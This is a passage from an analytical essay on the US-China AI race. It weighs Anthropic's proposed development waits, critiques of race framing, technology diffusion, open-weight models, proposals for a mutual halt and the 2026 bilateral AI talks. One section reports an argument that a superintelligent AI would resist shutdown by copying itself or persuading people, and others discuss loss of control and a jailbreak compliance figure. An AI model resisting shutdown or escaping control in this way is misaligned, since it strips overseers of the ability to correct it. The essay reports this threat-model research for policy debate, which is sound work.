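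Even that figure overstates the delay, as Häggström points out, because it assumes that companies make no progress during the waits. In practice a company would continue its research with its older models and lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If, for illustration, each new model made research 50 percent faster, the work a company did during a 14-day wait would have taken a little over nine days with the new model. The wait would therefore delay the company by less than five days.

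| Length of each wait | Total delay over six generations if research stops during the waits | Total delay if each new model would make research 50 percent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days |

The longer waits Amodei wants in law would matter more. At the upper end, they would provide the extra year or so he hopes for, but would also use up an American lead of six to twelve months if China kept its pace. At the lower end, they would fit within that lead but add only a few months. A wait delays progress more when new models speed up research more, which is also when extra time for safety is most valuable.

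Amodei describes the 14-day delay as an experiment and says it may become longer. He says even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors to keep releasing models.

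Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei replies, in effect, that Anthropic can do more good as a leading company, because rivals copy a leader's safety practices to attract staff and customers, a process he calls a "race to the top". He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

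### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Amodei's limit on slowing down makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. He argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Turning a better model into drones requires finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and organizing military units, and China might be ahead or behind in any of these. He also objects that Amodei warns AI could escape human control but then treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This objection is weaker, because Amodei considers both the possibility that China fails to control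 its AI and the possibility that it succeeds.

Anthropic's 2028 paper contains some evidence for the first danger. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government center found that when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show weaker protection against misuse, but they are less useful for judging whether Chinese developers would lose control of a powerful model.

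Anthropic writes that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. That partly answers Bauschard, since software can spread quickly through an existing fleet. But it does not show that a lead of a few months would let one army dominate another that has its own drones and defenses.

Bauschard also fears that a large American lead could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to general AI. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Both are predictions about how China's government would react to a gap much larger than today's.

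### Containment and commercial interest

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while calling for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to hold China back. The plan does contain both, and Amodei reasons that the restrictions make it safe for Americans to slow down. But they also give Beijing a reason to refuse the cooperation that his third step requires. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labeled it "authoritarian" and a "grave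 danger".

Some Chinese critics go further and deny that the American companies mean to slow down at all. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times in September, said, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Anthropic later decided to put off its own training run, which is weak evidence against that claim.

The distrust extends beyond officials and state media. Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to provide it. Someone with his view would see an American lead that Anthropic helps to lock in as the danger itself.

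American critics question whether commercial interest plays a part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. An opinion article in The Daily Wire makes much the same charge of regulatory capture as Sacks. Amodei's draft law would protect small newcomers by exempting companies far from the frontier, but companies just behind Anthropic would still bear its costs.

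Delaying its own model is a better test of Anthropic's sincerity than supporting export controls, which also hinder its Chinese competitors. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. So far, investors do not seem to mind the latest delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders expected the six-week delay to cost the company little, or thought a reputation for caution justified the delay.

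## The case that there is no single race to lose

Trump and Amodei disagree about how fast American developers should go, but both think the country with the best models gains great power over the others. Some lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists doubt this. They argue from different starting points, so a reader can accept one argument and reject another.

### Rules that pay off whatever China does

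Sunstein applies his point about the Clean Air Act to ordinary law too. Nobody would tell American courts to refuse lawsuits over a power plant's smoke until China allows them too. AI companies are already liable for libel, trespass and fraud, and prosecutors can charge them with crimes. He thinks it would be hard to defend exempting them from these laws until China imposes similar constraints on its own companies.

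He then imagines an AI Regulatory Commission that builds on this law, as the Federal Trade Commission does, and goes somewhat beyond it to protect property or cybersecurity. The commission might turn out to be a bad idea, but mostly for reasons unrelated to China's actions.

Climate change is a harder comparison because greenhouse gases from any country warm the whole planet. Sunstein thinks American cuts are probably worthwhile even if China makes none. The cuts also reduce other pollutants that kill people, and slightly less warming still benefits Americans. He suspects acting at home encourages other countries to act, though he admits this would take much more argument to establish.

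Matt Reardon, a reader, replied under the essay that AI may differ in kind from emissions. Each ton of emissions avoided does a little good, and a late start does a little harm. With AI, the winner might take everything once capabilities pass some threshold, and the same work carries a small chance of disaster for everybody. Reardon grants that some AI rules are worth having regardless of competition. But he thinks the current debate is about rules strong enough to protect against threats to human survival, which would restrain the work that might decide who wins. He writes that "we just don't know" whether the stakes are like this.

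Reardon is right that the comparison with pollution breaks down if a short delay can make a country lose everything. Even then, a rule in one country can reduce a danger that two countries create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese AI each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. If American rules cut the American chance to 2 percent and China changes nothing, the total falls to about 12 percent. The rules fail to help only if they raise some other risk by at least as much, for instance by giving a decisive lead to a less careful developer.

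Sunstein's conclusion leaves room for that worry. He favors the commission on condition that it protects against serious domestic risks, does not stifle desirable innovation and does not endanger US interests. His example of a bad rule is one that stops AI from launching cyberattacks but also holds back AI that could defend against them. Someone who fears a permanent Chinese lead could agree and still oppose a limit on the speed of development, on the grounds that it would endanger US interests. The argument supports liability and consumer protection much more firmly than it supports such a limit.

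### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the winner-take-all assumption. They see no endpoint in AI comparable to the Moon landing that ended the space race. To make a victory last, they argue, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. They write that officials who have such measures in mind should say so publicly.

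People who doubt that there is a single race also think that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said little about its method, but the release proved that the approach worked, and other developers shifted their work toward it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Google had earlier published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

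Arbel and Tokson acknowledge counterexamples. A few countries and companies have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and knowledge that engineers pick up on the job, while advances in AI spread through papers, online access to models and researchers who change employers. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a country without enough advanced chips could understand a rival's method perfectly and still be unable to apply it at the same scale.

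For an American lag to be temporary, knowledge would also have to leak out of China. Chinese developers now publish many of their models, but they are behind and could stop publishing if they got ahead. American companies would still see what was possible from Chinese products, as DeepSeek did from o1.

The professors treat self-improving AI as the main possible exception, but even then they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. They are less consistent about what a lead is worth. They write that a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards", but also that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could bring enormous strategic advantages. They respond that building it before anyone can control it would be "collective suicide". That is a strong reason not to race, but it does not show that the winner's lead would be small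 or short.

Talk of a race can also help create one. Each government sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, and a government that expected its rival to gain a superweapon might strike first. Some developers may also use the race as an excuse to test less. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to treat a lead in AI like a lead in any other industry. In their view, it is worth having and supporting with chips and power plants, but legislators should still weigh the costs and benefits of each rule, as they do for medicines and cars.

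### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how soon the effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in the models. AI may well find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They fault AI executives for ignoring such bottlenecks, and also some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the models down.

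Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, adoption trails invention by decades, largely because of safety concerns.

If most institutions take years to adopt AI, a lag of a few months at the frontier matters little for most of the economy. A hospital that needs five years to reorganize its work around AI gains only a small head start from getting a model six months sooner. This argument is weaker for uses that face few institutional barriers, such as a government using a new model to break into foreign computers or a company using it for AI research.

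Kapoor and his co-authors have therefore begun to test AI research directly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The group sees a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and messier ones. It plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which is necessary because such results can become outdated within months. The finding is compatible with Amodei's statement that AI has drastically sped up progress at the frontier, since an agent that cannot produce a good paper alone may still write most of a researcher's code.

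### Why wide use mattered more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Several scholars discuss it with him in a review roundtable, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues against the theory of "leading sectors", on which a country rises by dominating innovation in an important new industry and profiting from it before others catch up. On that theory it matters a great deal who is first. His own explanation runs as follows:

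1. A few inventions are general-purpose technologies. They keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. Electricity is one.
2. They raise a country's productivity only after a long delay, often of decades, because businesses in many industries have to learn how to use them.
3. Some countries shorten the delay through what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning education and training that turn out large numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.
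4. The country that spreads the technology through most of its economy grows faster for a long time, and can overtake a rival with more famous inventors.

He tests this on three industrial revolutions.

| Industrial revolution | What spread | Who gained most | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mechanization and the factory system | Britain | Trade associations and evening lectures produced many engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs |
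| Second | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States | American manufacturers used them across many industries, while Germany excelled in chemistry |
| Third | Computers | United States | Computer science degrees widened the pool of skills, while Japan excelled in consumer electronics |

Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese companies dominated several new industries in the 1980s, so a believer in leading sectors would have expected Japan to take over economic leadership, but it did not. David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers other explanations. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and its governments put off economic reforms for decades. Ding replies that Japan came close. In the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output about 71 percent, whereas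 China's total output today is around 65 percent. His figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but they do not rule out that political stagnation held it back more than the slow spread of computers did.

ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes Ding's finding that China is much worse at spreading new technology than most accounts assume, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at it. He points to China's weaker training in software engineering and its businesses' lower use of information technology. He thinks officials in Washington worry too much about inventions leaking out and do more damage by shutting out Chinese students, who would increase America's supply of AI engineers.

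If Ding is right, a country can trail at the frontier and still come out ahead, as the United States did when German chemists were the best in the world. But his theory also allows for a slow, lasting loss. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, observes that if the delays are this long, a change in which power leads begins decades before anyone sees it. A country could neglect adoption for twenty years and discover the consequences too late to fix them quickly.

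### Where AI may break the pattern

Drezner also objects that nobody can reliably recognize a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess, for example by counting how many kinds of patents mention a technology.

AI might spread faster than the technologies in Ding's examples, which would shorten the long delay in his second step. Generative AI, which produces text and images, has reached 53 percent of the population, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). It spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. This is not yet the kind of adoption Ding means, since a person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon but a factory needs longer to reorganize production.

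Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Unlike a steam engine, a capable AI system might teach people to use it, as well as write the software a business needs and connect it to the old systems. The country with the best models would then have plenty of AI systems that could do skilled engineering work, limited mainly by how many chips it had to run them on. A lead at the frontier would matter more, and America's advantage in training people, which Ding relies on, would matter less.

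AI that does its own research would be a bigger departure from the past. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still directed the research. If AI took over that work, one country might pull far ahead before adoption across the economy had time to matter. Ding does not address this possibility in his roundtable reply, and his historical cases cannot settle it.

Physical work will probably follow the old pattern for longer. In the Stanford figures, robots succeeded at 89 percent of tasks in simulations but only 12 percent in real households. As long as people have to build, install and repair most machines, engineers and factories will limit how fast AI can change the economy, however good the models are.

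### Which country uses AI more

Few figures compare the two countries directly, and the available evidence measures different things. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, but spending on building AI is a poor measure of how many businesses use it. China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, interprets a survey of companies in both countries as a sign of Chinese strength in AI for the physical world.

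Chinese state companies can move quickly when the government wants them to. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, more than twenty centrally owned industrial companies, including the oil company Sinopec, began building it into their operations. The example comes from a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CNAS adds that such tools mostly speed up separate tasks and do not yet run whole industrial operations. Ding might say that an announcement by a state oil company is a poor measure of diffusion, which depends on thousands of ordinary businesses. But his book predates this adoption, so its judgment of China may need revising.

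### Which country's models the world uses

There is more evidence about the world market, and on its face it favors China. The best American models are closed, so customers send requests to the developer's servers and pay for each use. Chinese developers more often release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, moved toward open release in the first half of 2025.

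Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees this as a deliberate strategy to lead through cheap models that the whole world can use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives industry constraints as a reason too, alongside government policy. Either way, the models have found users:

- Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to a spring report from Hugging Face (2026). That was the largest share of any country.
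- Alibaba says that people downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to a Fortune (2026) article published in August.
- Developers have built more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen, compared with 83,000 of Google's models, as Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports from Hugging Face's data. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000.

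These numbers exaggerate China's position in AI as a whole because they leave out closed models, and therefore most use of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Downloads also measure use poorly. One company may automatically download a model thousands of times, while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

Very small models, far from the frontier, with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). No model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. This may be because programmers who have built software around a small model that works tend not to replace it, which would weaken the argument that customers switch easily.

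### Whether customers could switch back

David Sacks fears dependence on Chinese technology, and the White House's AI Action Plan similarly predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". A temporary American lag could become permanent in this way only if foreign customers adopted Chinese technology during the lag and then found it too expensive to leave after American products improved.

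Models are the weakest basis for such dependence. People give them instructions in ordinary language, so a prompt written for one model usually works reasonably well on another. DeepSeek designed its programming interface to accept requests in OpenAI's format, which makes it easy for customers to switch between the two companies in either direction. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects. People find it hard to leave a social network that all their friends are on, but a model does not become much more useful to one customer because others use it too.

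A Ugandan developer built Sunflower, a multilingual model, on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but chose Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. According to Munga, the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, fit on a phone, and could handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better. One developer is weak evidence, and this one changed models for a new project, which is easier than replacing a model already in service.

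CNAS takes the opposite view. It says in its report that Chinese models sell for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and that their spread has created "structural dependence". The price difference explains why customers choose Chinese models, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to stay, because they can switch if a competitor charges less.

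CNAS is more persuasive about models inside long-lived products. BMW planned to start putting Qwen into its Chinese-made cars in 2026. Replacing a model in a car means retesting the car's software, and a hospital or a bank would face similar work. A company that has adapted a model to its own data would have to repeat the training and check that the new version makes no new mistakes. That might take months and cost a good deal, but it is an ordinary business expense that should fall as AI gets better at rewriting software.

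Chips tie customers more closely to a supplier, because programmers write AI software to suit a particular maker's chips and tools, most often Nvidia's. Moving it to another make can mean rewriting and retesting large parts of it. The buyer must also replace the hardware, but owners do that every few years anyway as better chips appear, so they get regular chances to change suppliers. To win them over, China would first need chips to spare, and its manufacturers have struggled to meet demand at home. Customers can also run Chinese models such as Qwen on American chips, so a country that adopts those models won't necessarily buy Huawei's processors.

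Telecom equipment comes closest to real lock-in, because an operator has antennas on thousands of masts and needs them all to work together. When the British government decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G networks, it gave operators until the end of 2027. Seven years is a long time in AI, but the decision shows that a government can undo even this kind of dependence if it is willing to pay.

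Standards could slow an American comeback even if no individual customer were locked in. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe how China's diplomats are promoting their approach to AI governance at the United Nations, and consider this a threat to America's position. If many countries adopted safety tests or purchasing rules that suited Chinese products, American companies would have to adapt or lose sales. But governments can rewrite such rules, and language models do not need a shared technical standard the way phones and masts do.

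The money from foreign customers might matter more than their habits, because it could pay for the next generation of Chinese models. But Osaji notes that developers struggle to earn money from open-weight models, which people can download and run without them, so Chinese companies need to keep their costs low. Alibaba therefore earns much less from its 3 billion downloads than a company that charged for every request would earn from the same amount of use.

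Open weights also limit how far the Chinese government could exploit foreign dependence on Chinese models. The Chinese editors who introduced the CNAS translation point out that Washington has used the world's reliance on American technology as a weapon, for example by restricting software in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Beijing could not switch off a model that a foreign company already runs on its own computers. It could stop the release of newer versions, which would hurt the company, but the company would still have a working model while it looked for another supplier.

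### What this means for rules on applications

If wide use matters more than being first, legislators should worry less about safety duties on frontier developers than about laws like Colorado's, which might discourage a dentist or a machine shop from adopting AI. Ding's theory therefore lends some support to Trump's complaint about fifty rulebooks, at least where the rules cover applications, because a small company is less able than Google to learn what each state requires.

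Kapoor and his co-authors warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such restrictions keep people from benefits already available and, in Ding's terms, lengthen the delay before a technology raises productivity.

Other rules may speed up adoption. A hospital that cannot tell whether a diagnostic tool works will hesitate to buy it even if the law allows it, and a trustworthy test could help the hospital decide sooner. For a similar reason, Arbel and Tokson want American companies to compete on safety and reliability. China also regulates AI applications, so American businesses would not be the only ones that have to comply with rules.

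A bad rule on AI applications is also easier to recover from than a lost lead in self-improving AI would be. Once a legislature repeals the rule, businesses can immediately adopt the latest models, although they will have missed some years of learning how to use them. The longer the rule lasts, the more of that experience their Chinese competitors will have gained.

Sunstein's and Ding's arguments have different implications for a rule against discrimination by automated hiring systems. Such discrimination harms Americans whatever China does, so it is the kind of harm that Sunstein thinks the United States should feel free to regulate alone. But the rule would fall on the ordinary employers whose use of AI, on Ding's account, decides which country gains most. A legislator who accepted both arguments would still regulate these systems, but would take particular care to make the rule cheap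 for small businesses to follow.

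## The case for a mutual halt, and whether China would join one

Even if the United States could recover from falling behind China, advocates of a mutual halt argue that neither country could recover if a developer in either one built superintelligence and could not control it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a superintelligent system would have reason to resist being switched off, because an AI system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running and has more resources. It could copy itself across the internet as computer viruses do, or persuade people to leave it running.

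They do not consider this certain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A review from the same year found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

### Stopping together

PauseAI wants to ban only the development of more powerful general-purpose models, until researchers can prove them safe and the public has democratic control over them. The group mainly wants an international treaty, and in its *FAQ* it expects China to sign if the treaty guarantees that other countries will stop. The *FAQ* adds that China already has stricter AI rules than almost any other country, and that a controlling government has more reason to fear a technology it cannot predict. It also says China was the only country to mention a possible pause when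 the UN Security Council discussed AI safety. That is weak evidence, because a diplomat can mention a pause without committing his government to one. China's rules also haven't stopped its developers from building better models.

ControlAI, another campaign group, opposes the United States stopping alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call an American ban on new data centers "unilateral disarmament". They think it would weaken the country's economy and army without preventing superintelligence. American companies could build data centers abroad instead, or spend the money on better algorithms. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent now costs about $73. With similar gains, companies could run much more powerful models in the data centers they already have.

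Leahy and Alfour propose a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first. Members would monitor one another and punish violations with export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. They also write that countries have a right to defend themselves against anyone who pursues superintelligence. They still want each country to ban superintelligence even if no others do, because a system that nobody can control threatens the government of the country that builds it.

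The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill. By Leahy and Alfour's reasoning, the ban on superintelligence would be worthwhile whatever China did, but the pause would weaken the United States unless China paused too.

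Opponents of a mutual halt sometimes argue as if only America would stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. That reply doesn't address the proposal, because under the agreement China would stop too. A more careful opponent would say that China would cheat, leaving America to halt alone.

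### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar project for artificial general intelligence.

The argument for a mutual halt starts from two assumptions that people who want to race already make. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. Otherwise, it would matter much less who finished first. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise, China would have no reason to race. The argument is not meant to prove that superintelligence is near or that its makers would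 lose control of it.

The first danger they derive is war. If an American project threatened to leave China defenseless, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack before the Americans finished it. They might choose cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers, hoping to avoid a wider war. In one war game about such a race, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

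Better security would not remove this danger. If Chinese spies can steal the model, China keeps up and the American lead disappears, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- China has not noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
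- The United States hides how close it is. This is unlikely to work, because China could watch its data centers, power use, supply chains and researchers.
- China thinks it can win. The race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

The next danger is loss of control. One country's superintelligence could overpower everyone else's AI and armies only if it improved extremely fast, because slower progress would give rivals warning and time to copy the work or stop it. But the faster it improved, the less time researchers would have to check whether their safeguards still worked on each new system. If they lost control of an AI that could defeat every army, it would threaten their own country too.

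Even an obedient superintelligence could destroy American democracy. The few people controlling it, at a company or in a government agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could carry out a coup much more easily. A rushed, secret project would leave Congress and the public little chance to prevent this.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants superintelligence as a weapon, but weak against David Sacks's version of the China argument, which is about whose chips and models the world buys and does not depend on a decisive military advantage.

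A supporter of racing could accept all three dangers and still think a Chinese victory would be worse. Katzke and Futerman admit that this can be rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it.

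When some feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman ask governments for less sacrifice. In their example, the United States would stop out of self-interest alone if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

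### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the effort. It might first hack the rival's training runs and, if that failed, attack the data centers. Knowing this, neither side would make the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that the United States keep competing in chips and military technology, and does not propose a general halt.

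If they are right, losing the lead need not be permanent, because the country behind could prevent the leader from pulling away. That would protect the United States as well as China.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act in time. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large program, and bombing the data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Still, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then, it might be too late for sabotage. If governments do take the threat seriously, they may misjudge a rival's progress and attack a project that was far from succeeding. Taiwan makes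 a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

### What China's government and companies want

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This fits the view that Chinese planners put adoption ahead of having the best model. But the government's priorities could change, particularly if it saw the United States racing for a weapon.

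A government that mainly wants AI in its factories would give up little by agreeing never to build superintelligence. But it might also see little reason to negotiate about a danger it considers remote, especially if inspections or limits on computing power slowed the spread of AI in industry. Chinese officials already suspect that American talk of slowing down is a way to hold China back.

*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That month President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi also urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Open release is hard to combine with a halt, because a developer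 cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

China has also taken part in Western-led safety efforts. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on AI safety, and it has co-sponsored a UN resolution on the subject. Neither required it to stop building more capable models.

Less is known about the views of people inside Chinese companies. Leahy and Alfour say Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence. Hajdari cites industry observers who say many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on making their models more capable. A halt would frustrate Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wants cheap, open AI for everyone. A few companies and one popular post are too little evidence to tell what most Chinese researchers think. The government's view probably matters more, since the government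 decides which models companies may release.

### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi visited Washington the following week, after which the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither side made clear which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

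*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November cover?") is an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It reports that people involved on the Chinese side said time had been short in September and that they would take up specific issues in November. The article suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to do so. It also proposes giving more countries a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that Washington might move slowly but that his state could try cooperating first.

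Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety a week after Xi's visit ended, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

His Treasury secretary, Bessent, continued to support the talks, saying on November 10 that the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance them. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

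The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Both statements appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

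It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the summit. On November 24, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri and still described the round as set for November. Abiri wants the two governments' next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

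So far neither government has agreed to slow down. An incident channel helps them avoid misunderstandings after something goes wrong, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A shared definition of a serious loss of control would be more useful for a halt, because a treaty has to state what it forbids.

The talks also provide little evidence about whether China would refuse to slow down, as the claim assumes. Amodei wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments as the third step of his plan, but Trump opposes any slowdown. Beijing has therefore not had to accept or refuse an American offer to halt.

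### What a treaty could verify

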